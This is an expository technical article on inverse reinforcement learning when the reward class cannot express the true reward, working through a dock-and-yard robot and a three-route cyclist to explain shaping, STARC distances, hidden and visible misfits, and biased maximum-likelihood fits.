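# Inverse reinforcement learning when the reward class cannot express the true reward

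## Background: inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen in an environment, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with observed behaviour and tries to infer the reward function. It is related to revealed preference in economics. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention its use by scientists who study animal behaviour and by engineers whose tasks are easier to demonstrate than to specify.

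The designer of an IRL algorithm chooses a parameterisation of the reward, such as a weighted sum of a few measured quantities. The algorithm can return only rewards that some setting of the parameters produces, and the set of these rewards is its reward class. If the agent's true reward lies outside the class, the algorithm will usually still return a reward from the class.

### A small environment

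The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics τ, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The dynamics give the probability τ(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action in each state. The return of a run is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. A policy's expected return, J(π), is its average return over runs. Under a given reward function, policies with higher expected return rank higher.

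A robot is either at its dock or in the yard. At each step it stays where it is or drives to the other place, and driving always succeeds. Staying in the yard earns a reward of 1, because the robot gets work done there. Driving in either direction earns −1, and staying at the dock earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the robot starts at the dock. If it drives to the yard and stays there forever, its return is −1 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Staying at the dock forever gives a return of 0, and driving back and forth forever gives −10.

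### The inverse problem and its two uses

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the robot's policy but not its reward R, and tries to infer R. The observer usually also knows the dynamics and the discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for inferring R. One is to build a machine that imitates the demonstrator, in which case the reward is only a means to that end. The other is to learn what the demonstrator wants.

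Suppose the observer's guess leaves out the cost of driving, giving a reward of 1 for staying in the yard and 0 for everything else. The best policy under this free-travel reward is still to drive out and stay, so the reward is good enough for an engineer who wants a second robot like the first. But the free-travel reward scores both waiting and shuttling at 0, while their scores under the true reward differ by 10. If the yard closed for a day and no work were available, a robot planning with the free-travel reward might drive back and forth until evening, because it would have no reason to prefer waiting. Learning what an agent wants therefore requires more of the inferred reward than imitation does. The reward must be right about behaviour that nobody observed, and sometimes about conditions that did not hold during the demonstration.

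### Three behavioural models

To infer a reward from a policy, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is a rule mapping rewards to policies that the algorithm can invert. Three behavioural models dominate the literature, and two of them use the optimal Q-function. Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At the dock, the robot's Q⋆ is 8 for driving and 7.2 for staying, because staying wastes one step and so yields 0.9 × 8.

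Optimality is the simplest model. The agent takes only actions that maximise Q⋆, so the robot drives out with probability 1:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = max over b of Q⋆(s, b)

Boltzmann rationality adds noise. Every action has some chance, and better actions have a greater one:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q⋆(s, b))

Some papers call β the temperature and others call it the inverse temperature, but either way a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, the robot drives out with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), about 0.69.

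Under maximum causal entropy the agent is optimal after all, though for a modified goal. It maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

E[ Σ_t γᵗ ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and α sets its weight. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q-function in place of Q⋆. The soft version satisfies

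Qˢ(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Qˢ(S′, b) / α) ]

where the expectation runs over next states S′. With α = 1 the robot drives out with probability of about 0.59. The figure is lower than under Boltzmann rationality because the dock, where the two actions are nearly as good as each other, is a place to collect the entropy bonus, and the yard is not. As a psychological justification, Skalse and Abate offer a traveller who takes a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes. A person who sometimes makes mistakes has reason to avoid plans that a single mistake ruins.

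So one reward yields three different policies. The reward inferred from a policy therefore depends on the model of behaviour, and no model this simple describes people exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even a mild error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

### Common reward classes

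The most permissive classes are tabular, with one free number for every case they distinguish. In the robot's world, a reward that may depend on state, action and next state has eight free numbers (two states, two actions, two next states). A reward on states and actions has four. A reward on states alone has two and cannot express the robot's true reward, which differs between staying in the yard and driving away from it.

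Going from eight numbers to four is harmless in one fixed environment, because averaging any reward R(s, a, s′) over next states gives a reward on states and actions under which every policy has the same expected return. The average depends on the dynamics, so the equivalence no longer holds when the dynamics change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a designer who models a task can always shrink the reward's domain by adding auxiliary states that record what happened, but an observer inferring a reward may have no data about such states. Using a smaller domain then means making an assumption about the agent that may be false.

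Large environments have too many cases for a table. The classic remedy is a reward linear in features, where a feature is a measured property φᵢ(s, a) of a state or action and the algorithm learns one weight for each:

R(s, a) = w₁ φ₁(s, a) + … + w_k φ_k(s, a)

For the robot, let φ₁ equal 1 when it stays in the yard and φ₂ equal 1 when it drives. The true reward is then φ₁ − φ₂. Without φ₂, the class contains only multiples of φ₁, the free-travel reward. This class is restricted, meaning that it leaves out some of the rewards definable on the environment.

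Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a flexible function with many parameters. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, but if its only input is the state, the reward it gives can depend only on the state, however large the network is.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even with the right behavioural model, unlimited data and an unrestricted reward class, the observer cannot identify a single reward function. The ambiguity is the set of rewards consistent with the observed policy under the behavioural model, and two kinds of change to the reward generate most of it.

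One is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, the state's potential, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any run, the added terms cancel in pairs because each step subtracts what the previous step added for the state it entered. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every policy. In the robot example, if the potential is 0 at the dock and 10 in the yard, driving out adds 0.9 × 10 = 9, staying in the yard adds 9 − 10 = −1, driving back adds −10, and staying at the dock adds 0.

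| | True reward | Shaped reward | Free-travel reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive out | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Stay in yard | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drive back | −1 | −11 | 0 |
| Return: drive out, then work | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Return: wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return: shuttle forever | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The true and shaped rewards give the same returns, but someone who read the shaped reward as a motive would conclude that the robot likes arriving in the yard, dislikes leaving it, and is indifferent to the work. The cancellation also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.4, the true reward gives driving out a negative return (−1 + 0.4/0.6, about −0.33) and makes waiting the best policy, while the shaped reward still gives driving out a return of 8.

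Next-state redistribution (S′-redistribution in the papers) requires stochastic dynamics. Suppose the yard gate sometimes sticks, so that a drive from the dock succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot at the dock. The true reward is −1 in both cases. An alternative reward gives −2 when the robot gets through and +3 when the gate stops it. Its average is also −1, since 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1. Expected returns depend on rewards only through such averages, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. Rewards for transitions with probability zero can take any value. Again, the equivalence holds only for one environment. If the gate starts to fail half the time, the true reward for trying is still −1, but the alternative now averages +0.5 and so encourages the attempt instead of penalising it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the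 new dynamics differ from the old, for any chosen average, some reward that was indistinguishable from the true one under the old dynamics has that average under the new ones.

The extent of this ambiguity depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and colleagues show that a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. An observer who knows β can even recover the reward's scale, because doubling the robot's reward raises its chance of driving out from 0.69 to 0.83. An optimal policy is much less informative. It shows only which actions are best, so the true reward and the free-travel reward both fit it. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since it makes every policy optimal, unless the observer assumes that the agent takes each of its optimal actions some of the time.

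### When two rewards rank policies alike

Two rewards are order-equivalent in an environment if they put all its policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2023, Theorem 2.6) prove that this holds exactly when one reward can be turned into the other through a combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant.

One half of the theorem is easy to show. Redistribution leaves expected returns unchanged, shaping shifts them all by the same amount, and scaling multiplies them all by the same positive factor, so none of the three changes the order of policies. The other half is easier to see with a geometric picture from the longer paper by Skalse and Abate. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which lists the discounted frequency with which the policy passes through each transition. Expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied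 by the reward for its transition, so it is a linear function of the occupancy measure. Two linear functions that order all occupancy measures in the same way can differ only by a positive factor and by directions in which the occupancy measures do not vary. Those directions are exactly shaping and redistribution. With n states and m actions, removing them reduces the space of rewards from n × m × n dimensions to n × (m − 1), or from eight to two for the robot.

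Together with the ambiguity results, the theorem implies that an algorithm with the correct Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy model and unlimited data returns a reward that is order-equivalent to the true one. This guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstration, and it assumes that the algorithm's reward class contains the true reward.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

When two rewards are not order-equivalent, we need a measure of how much their rankings of policies differ. Euclidean distance is misleading for this purpose. The true and shaped rewards in the table are 13.5 apart, even though they rank all policies identically. Multiplying the true reward by 0.01 gives a reward that is only 0.03 from its own negative, which ranks policies in the reverse order.

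*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a family of distances that standardise both rewards before comparing them. The version in Skalse and Abate's sensitivity analysis considers all the rewards that differ from a given one by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, and picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length. It then divides that reward by its length to remove the scale. The distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their standardised forms, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the rewards are order-equivalent, and 1 for a reward and its negative, unless all policies are equally good under that reward.

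In the robot's world with the working gate, the shortest equivalent of the true reward is about 0.25 for staying at the dock, −0.72 for driving out, 1.25 for staying in the yard and −0.78 for driving back. For the free-travel reward, the numbers in the same order are −0.25, −0.22, 0.75 and −0.28. Scaled to length one, both rewards are points on a circle, because only two dimensions are left, and the angle between them is about 29 degrees. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between these points, which is 0.25. It is above zero even though the two rewards have the same optimal policy, because they differ in how they value waiting and shuttling.

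Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that every distance in the family gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Regret here is the true reward lost by switching from one policy to another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. Both bounds contain constants that depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.25 does not translate into a loss of 25%. The free-travel reward ranks shuttling at least as high as waiting, but switching from waiting to shuttling loses 10 out of a possible 18 in true reward.

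They also measured how well such distances correlate with regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier measure that corrects for potential shaping and scale but not for redistribution. Distances estimated from samples in a continuous environment, a simulated robot arm, were much less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance between a reward and its own potential-shaped copy was 0.90, where the exact value is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the negated reward farthest away at 1.71. Outside small finite environments, the ranking of several candidate rewards is therefore more reliable than any single estimate.

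## What it means for a reward class to be too small

An algorithm can recover the right ranking of policies even if its reward class omits the true reward, because the class may contain another reward that ranks every policy the same way. This substitute is as good as the true reward as long as the environment stays the same. A class can also lack any such substitute but contain a reward that predicts the observed behaviour perfectly, in which case the problem can't be detected from the data.

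### Four cases

Let C be the reward class, R⋆ the true reward and f the behavioural model, so that the observer sees the policy f(R⋆). Assume that R⋆ is a function of state, action and next state (no such function can express a goal that depends on a longer history). Then exactly one of the following holds.

1. Exact fit: C contains R⋆.
2. Equivalent fit: C does not contain R⋆, but it contains a reward that is order-equivalent to R⋆.
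3. Hidden misfit: C contains no reward that is order-equivalent to R⋆, but it contains some R with f(R) = f(R⋆), which therefore predicts the observed policy.
4. Visible misfit: C contains no reward that is order-equivalent to R⋆, and none that predicts the observed policy.

A reward class is too small for a given true reward and environment when it results in a misfit, whether hidden or visible. A restricted class is not necessarily too small, because what it leaves out may not change how policies are ranked.

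The robot that drives between its dock and the yard shows how much a reward class can leave out. If the class has only two features, one for driving out and one for driving back, no weights produce the true reward, which gives 1 for staying in the yard. But the weights 8 and −11 produce the potential-shaped reward, which ranks all policies the same way. In fact, for any reward the robot could have, these two features can produce one that ranks policies the same way, even though a full reward has eight free numbers. With γ = 0.9, a potential of Φ at a place adds 0.9Φ − Φ = −0.1Φ to the reward for staying there, so setting Φ to ten times that reward cancels it and shifts its value onto the driving actions.

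The trick works in any finite environment. If we pick one action in each state and use the value of always taking those actions as the potential, shaping brings the expected rewards of those actions to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this "anchor action" method to a wider set of conditions, each of which selects one reward from a family of shaped rewards.

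Two rewards in a class can be equivalent even when neither shaping nor redistribution alone turns one into the other. In the class of rewards on states and actions, shaping usually makes a reward depend on the next state, which moves it out of the class, and redistribution alone cannot turn one member into another. Skalse and Abate point out that the two combined can, since adding γ E[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), with the expectation taken over next states, gives an equivalent reward in the class for any potential Φ. Someone who tested the two changes separately would wrongly conclude that the class contains almost no equivalent rewards.

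In research on the statistics of imitation, "reward realizability" is the assumption that the reward class contains the true reward. Even when it holds, learning can be difficult in problems with more than one step. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a family of environments in which the reward class contains only the true reward, so the learner already knows it. A learner that can interact with the environment still needs data from rarely visited decision states, because the right action there depends on the dynamics, which the reward does not describe. For single-step problems, the paper credits Joshi and colleagues (2026) with proving that reward realizability is enough to learn from.

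### An equivalent fit that depends on the odds

Suppose an agent makes one choice and then the game ends. It can gamble, winning 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, or take a safe 2.5. The same gamble can win or lose, so the true reward depends on the next state. A class of rewards that depend only on the current state and action cannot express it.

Such a class can assign gambling its average reward, 0.3 × 10 = 3, and assign playing safe 2.5. Every policy then has the same expected return as under the true reward, so the algorithm loses nothing. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 gambles with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), about 0.62, and the assigned rewards give the same probability.

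If the winning probability falls to 0.1, gambling is worth only 1 on average. A planner that uses the stored reward still gambles, because the stored value is still 3, and gives up an average of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 per play. The stored value combined the prize of 10, which the agent cares about, with the old lottery's winning probability of 0.3.

The stored reward ranks gambling higher, which is right when the winning probability is above 0.25 and wrong when it is below. With only two options, a ranking is either right or reversed, so the STARC distance between the stored and true rewards is 0 above this threshold and 1, the maximum, below it.

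The kind of fit also depends on the data. Say the observer watches the agent play both lotteries, and it gambles with probability 0.62 in the first and about 0.18 in the second. A table of state-action rewards must value gambling 0.5 more than playing safe to match the first, and 1.5 less to match the second. No single table can do both. The class and the true reward are the same as before, but the misfit is visible when the two environments are taken together.

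### When behaviour gives a misfit away

A hidden misfit cannot occur if the agent really is Boltzmann-rational with the assumed β and the observer knows its policy in every state. The reason is that the policy reveals the differences between Q-values. For any two actions a and b,

Q⋆(s, a) − Q⋆(s, b) = (log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)) / β

Suppose two rewards R₁ and R₂ predict the same policy. Their Q-functions then agree on every such difference, so they can differ only by some amount D(s) that is the same for all actions in a state. The value of a state is its largest Q-value, so the values differ by D(s) too. The expected reward for an action is its Q-value minus γ times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

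E[R₂(s, a, S′)] − E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = D(s) − γ E[D(S′)]

This is potential shaping with the potential −D. Any remaining difference between the two rewards does not change the expected values, so it is next-state redistribution. Neither change affects the ranking of policies, so every member of the class that predicts the policy is order-equivalent to the true reward. The same argument works for maximum causal entropy, with the soft Q-function and its soft maximum in place of Q⋆ and its maximum.

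Whether an observer can detect that a reward class is too small depends on which states they observe. Suppose the class has a single feature, so that the reward is w for staying in the yard and 0 for everything else. At the dock, driving out is better than staying by 0.8 under the true reward and by 0.9w under the one-feature reward, so setting w to 0.89 predicts the dock behaviour exactly. In the yard, staying is better by 3.8 under the true reward, so the robot stays with probability 0.98. With w = 0.89, the advantage is only 1.69 and the predicted probability is 0.84. An observer who watches both places therefore finds that no w fits. If the recordings stop whenever the robot leaves the dock, the observer finds a perfect fit and can't detect the misfit in the yard.

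"Visible" also means visible with unlimited data. Over ten observed decisions in the yard, the robot stays every time with probability 0.80 under the true reward and 0.18 under the fitted one. Seeing it stay all ten times is therefore some evidence against the fitted reward, but far from conclusive.

Under the optimality model, observing the robot in every state may not reveal that the reward class is too small. The robot always drives out and stays in the yard, and every positive w predicts this. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the environment has just one state and two actions, there are always two rewards that have the same optimal actions in every state but rank policies differently. If one of them is the true reward and the class contains only the other, optimal behaviour does not reveal the misfit. Optimal behaviour does determine the ranking in a few special cases. For example,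 if there is one state with three actions, and an agent that uses all of its optimal actions uses exactly two, then those two are equally good and the third is worse, which determines the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate regard these exceptions as marginal.

Every linear reward class without further constraints contains the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. Unless the algorithm assumes that the agent uses all of its optimal actions, the zero reward fits any behavior, so a misfit of the class is never visible, however poor its features are. Under that assumption, the zero reward fits only a policy that uses every action in every state.

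For the robot, with every state observed and the stricter version of optimality, the cases come out as follows.

| Rewards in the class | Optimality | Boltzmann rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on staying in the yard and on driving | Exact fit | Exact fit |
| Weights on driving out and on driving back | Equivalent fit | Equivalent fit |
| A weight on staying in the yard | Hidden misfit | Visible misfit |
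| Any reward on states alone | Hidden misfit | Visible misfit |
| A weight on driving | Visible misfit | Visible misfit |

The hidden misfits in the table don't harm imitation in the same environment. They are the worst outcome for someone who wants to learn the robot's true reward, because the model fits the robot's behavior even though the inferred reward is wrong.

When the misfit is visible, the algorithm still returns the best-fitting reward, which depends on how it measures fit. Skalse and Abate's general theorems on misspecification do not cover this situation, because their definition of robustness requires that the behavioural model be able to produce any policy the real agent could produce. They require this to avoid assuming anything about what an algorithm does with data that is impossible under its model. When they extend their theorems to restricted classes, they also assume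 that the true reward lies inside the class, so their guarantees for restricted classes apply directly only to exact fits.

### Why rewards on states alone usually fall short

With n states and m actions, a policy has n(m − 1) free parameters, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The space of rewards has the same dimension if we treat rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution as equivalent. To contain an equivalent of every reward, a class must cover all n(m − 1) dimensions.

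A reward that depends only on the state has n free parameters. Adding a constant c to the reward everywhere adds c / (1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so it doesn't change how policies rank. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that observing expert policies can never determine this constant. The class therefore has at most n − 1 effective dimensions, compared with the n(m − 1) needed. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is at most 99 compared with 300. Even with two actions, the class is at least one dimension short.

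The number can be lower still. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agent does, then a reward for sunshine adds the same amount to the return of every policy and has no effect on behaviour. Letting the reward depend on the state the agent enters, instead of the one it leaves, does not let the class express any more rankings of policies, because shaping with the potential −R/γ turns a reward of R(s′) into R(s)/γ.

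A true reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution over all tabular rewards has zero probability of being equivalent to a state-only reward. Real goals are not random draws, and an agent may care only about where it is, in which case a state-only class fits exactly. But such a goal is a special case, so a designer who picks a state-only class is making a substantive claim about the agent.

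An observer who knows the policy can test the claim. Theorem 5 of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a necessary and sufficient condition under maximum causal entropy. Fix a reference action a₀. A state-only reward explains the policy exactly when some function V on states solves

α (log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)) = γ Σ_s′ (τ(s′ | s, a) − τ(s′ | s, a₀)) V(s′)

for every state s and every other action a. These are n(m − 1) equations in n unknowns, and adding a constant to V changes nothing because the differences in transition probabilities sum to zero.

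The robot example gives two equations and effectively one unknown, the difference in value between the yard and the dock. Driving out and staying in the yard both lead to the yard, and the alternatives both lead to the dock. A state-only reward therefore implies that the robot drives out with the same probability as it stays in the yard. The real robot's probabilities are 0.69 and 0.98 if it is Boltzmann-rational, or about 0.59 and 0.97 if it maximises causal entropy with α = 1. They differ because the true reward includes a penalty for driving, which a state-only reward cannot express. The penalty makes the robot less likely to drive out and more likely to stay in the yard.

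Under the optimality model, the robot's behavior does not show the gap. A reward of 1 in the yard and 0 at the dock correctly predicts that the robot drives out and stays, but its STARC distance from the true reward is 0.54, about twice the free-travel reward's 0.25. This reward gives shuttling back and forth a return of 4.7 and waiting at the dock a return of 0, so a planner choosing between the two would shuttle. The true returns are −10 for shuttling and 0 for waiting.

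### Other errors with similar symptoms

Several other problems can leave an observer with a wrong reward or a poor fit, and enlarging the reward class cures none of them.

Ambiguity is nearly the opposite problem, because the class contains too many rewards that fit. More data does not help with either problem. Skalse and Abate show that restricting the class never increases ambiguity, so enlarging the class to fix a misfit can make the ambiguity worse.

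The term "parameter misspecification" can be confusing, because a reward class has parameters too. In the literature on behavioural models, it usually means that the behavioural model has the wrong value for something such as the discount factor or the dynamics. A wrong temperature is the mildest such error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this error is equivalent to rescaling the reward, because an entropy-regularised policy depends only on the product of the reward and the inverse temperature. If the demonstrator's inverse temperature is twice what the algorithm assumes, the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for twice the reward.

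Doubling the reward can compensate for the wrong temperature only if the class contains the doubled reward, and many algorithms bound the size of the weights. The robot's true weights, 1 for staying in the yard and −1 for driving, have a length of 1.41. A class that allows weight vectors up to length 2 contains them but excludes the doubled weights, which have a length of 2.83. The class therefore contains the true reward, but no member predicts the observed policy, because the temperature is wrong and the bound is too tight to compensate for it.

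The behavioural model can also be wrong, and a flexible reward class will conceal this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is the maximum-causal-entropy policy for some reward. So a perfect fit with a tabular class is no evidence that the agent maximises causal entropy. The paper distinguishes this behavioural misspecification from statistical misspecification, in which the functions used to estimate the policy or the Q-values cannot represent the correct ones. With a restricted reward class, a visible misfit may come from the class, the behavioural model or the estimation.

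An observer can also be wrong about the options the agent had. Suppose the robot sits at its dock because someone has locked the gate. An observer who believes the gate is open will infer that the robot prefers waiting to working, even if the reward class contains the true reward. This error is called choice-set misspecification, and Skalse and Abate credit Freedman, Shah and Dragan with studying it.

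A small policy class is the error most easily mistaken for a small reward class. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, study learners that cannot copy the expert, no matter what they infer about the reward. A self-driving car may fail to recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to at a junction. A humanoid robot has different joints from the person it imitates, and even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing. The paper explicitly assumes that the true reward is in the reward class.

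The learner in their setting looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under whichever reward is least favourable to it:

min over π in Π of max over r in C of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

Here π_E is the expert's policy and Π is the set of policies that the learner can carry out. If C is too small, the learner can match the expert on every reward in C while failing on the true one. For example, if C contains only rewards for staying in the yard and the yard is closed that day, a learner that shuttles matches an expert that waits at the dock under every reward in C.

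If Π is too small, the minimum runs over too few policies. Suppose a second robot has the exact true reward but no sensor for its location. It must drive with the same probability at every step, wherever it is, so it cannot drive out and then stay. Its best policy is to drive about 8% of the time, which gives it a return of about 1.9 instead of the expert's 8. More reward features would not help, because the robot already has the true reward.

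Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also bound the loss from a small policy class. For a finite set of policies, they describe an algorithm whose loss is, with high probability, at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The second, which more data does not reduce, is 3 / (1 − γ) times the distance between the expert's state-action distribution and the nearest one the learner can produce.

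Some algorithms reduce exploration by starting the learner's practice runs in states taken from the expert's demonstrations. A learner with a limited policy class may be unable to reach those states, like a humanoid that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get to that point. It may also be unable to carry on as the expert would, like a robot arm that brings a peg close to its hole but cannot insert it. The paper proposes adding starting states that the learner's own best policy would visit, and proves that practice works better when these are covered too. Its experiments on simulated control and locomotion tasks, which use extra data from sources other than the expert, support this.

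## What an algorithm infers when the true reward is missing

The theorems of Skalse and Abate do not apply when no reward in the class predicts the observed policy. The reward an algorithm returns in that case depends on its loss function, the quantity it minimises.

### Three routes and a missing feature

A cyclist chooses among three routes every morning. The fast one has broken glass on it. The cyclist's true reward is speed minus 3 times glass, and the cyclist is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. Since no choice affects later ones, a maximum-causal-entropy cyclist would behave the same way.

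| Route | Speed | Glass | True reward | Probability of choosing it | Probability under the speed-only fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.414 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.327 |
| Fast | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.090 | 0.259 |

Suppose the observer's data have no column for glass, so the reward class contains only rewards of the form w × speed. The observer fits w by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the w that makes the recorded choices most probable. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood of a choice is

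L(w) = w × (mean speed chosen) − log(1 + exp(w) + exp(2w))

The slope of L is the mean speed the cyclist chose minus the mean speed the model predicts, so at the maximum the two are equal. The cyclist's mean speed is 0.665 + 2 × 0.090 = 0.845. Writing x for exp(w), we need

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 0.845

which gives x = 0.791 and w = −0.23. The observer concludes that the cyclist dislikes speed, when the true weight on speed is +1.

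The fitted weight on speed has the wrong sign because speed is the only feature the model can use to explain why the cyclist avoids glass. Choosing routes at random would give an average speed of 1. The cyclist's average is lower, and a speed-only reward can produce that only with a negative weight. The fitted weight is negative whenever the penalty for glass is above 2, because the fast route is then worse than the slow one under the true reward. With a penalty of 1, the fitted weight would be 0.41, which has the right sign but is less than half the true value.

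On these three roads, the negative weight is a reasonable choice, given the class. The STARC distance between the fitted reward and the true one is 0.5. With a positive weight on speed, the distance would be 0.87, because that reward ranks the glassy route first. If the council sweeps the roads, the true rewards become 0, 1 and 2, but the fitted reward still ranks the slow route first. The distance therefore rises to 1, its maximum, and a planner that maximises the fitted reward picks the route the cyclist now likes least.

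### What maximum likelihood converges to

The same calculation works for any number of features. For a single choice with reward w · φ(a), the slope of the average log-likelihood is

E_observed[φ(a)] − E_w[φ(a)]

where the second average uses the probabilities that the weights w predict. The best-fitting reward therefore reproduces the average of every feature in the class, and nothing forces it to reproduce any other average. In the example it gets the mean speed exactly right and puts the cyclist on broken glass 26% of the time instead of 9%.

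Maximum likelihood can also be described as finding the nearest member of the class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the observed probabilities p to the predicted probabilities q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

The KL divergence from the observed distribution p to the model's distribution is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It equals Σ p log p minus the average log-likelihood, and the first term does not depend on the weights, so maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the divergence. For the cyclist, the divergence is 0.248 at w = −0.23, 0.266 at w = 0 and 0.730 at the true weight of 1. The best fit in the class, w = −0.23, is still poor and only slightly better than ignoring speed (w = 0).

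In problems with many steps, maximum causal entropy has the same property, provided that the algorithm weights the choice at time t by γᵗ. Under that model,

log π(a | s) = (Qˢ(s, a) − Vˢ(s)) / α

where Vˢ(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Qˢ(s, b) / α) is the soft value of a state. Since Qˢ is the expected reward plus γ times the soft value of the next state, the soft values cancel along a run in the same way as potentials do, leaving

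(J_w(π_E) − E[Vˢ(s₀)]) / α

J_w(π_E) is the demonstrator's expected return under the candidate reward, and its gradient in w is the vector of expected discounted feature totals that the demonstrator collects. The gradient of the soft value at the start is the corresponding vector for the model's own policy. A small change in the weights also changes that policy, but this has no first-order effect on the soft value because the policy already maximises expected reward plus entropy. The best fit therefore equates the two vectors, which are called feature expectations and matter later for the guarantees.

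Boltzmann rationality doesn't have this property over many steps, because Q⋆ assumes the agent acts optimally after the current choice, even though the agent doesn't. The fit still minimises KL divergence, but it balances the features that would follow each choice if the agent then acted optimally, and these may differ from the features the demonstrator collects.

When the class lacks the true reward, the weight the observer infers for the cyclist depends partly on the loss. If the observer regresses the logarithms of the choice probabilities on speed by ordinary least squares, the weight is −0.5. The true weight on speed is 1 and glass rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of speed, so the usual omitted-variable formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. Swapping p and q in the KL divergence gives −0.33. If the class contained the true reward, all three methods would return it, and the choice of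 loss would affect only how fast the observer learns and how easy the computation is.

### More data brings certainty about the wrong weight

Collecting more data removes the random error in the estimate but leaves the bias. Over 100 mornings, the evidence favours w = −0.23 over the true weight of 1 by a factor of about e⁴⁸ on average.

Bayesian methods have the same problem. They update a prior distribution over rewards into a posterior, which expresses uncertainty only about which member of the class is best. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that when the truth lies outside the model, the posterior concentrates near the members with the smallest KL divergence from it. The theorem assumes independent observations from one distribution, a prior with enough weight near the closest member, and a limit on the model's complexity.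 The cyclist's mornings meet these conditions.

Each state in a run of a Markov decision process depends on the one before, so observations along the run are not independent. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give a preliminary extension of their results to observations that are independent but come from different distributions. This would cover a cyclist whose roads change from day to day, but not successive states within a run. They also give examples in which a prior that puts weight near the closest member of the model class is not enough by itself to make the posterior concentrate there.

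For the cyclist, the posterior's spread depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood, which here is the variance of speed under the fitted model, 0.649. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior after n mornings is roughly normal, with standard deviation 1.24/√n. After 100 mornings the standard deviation is 0.12, and the observer is about 97% sure that the cyclist dislikes speed. After 1,000 mornings it is 0.04, so zero is six standard deviations from the posterior mean and the true weight is about 31.

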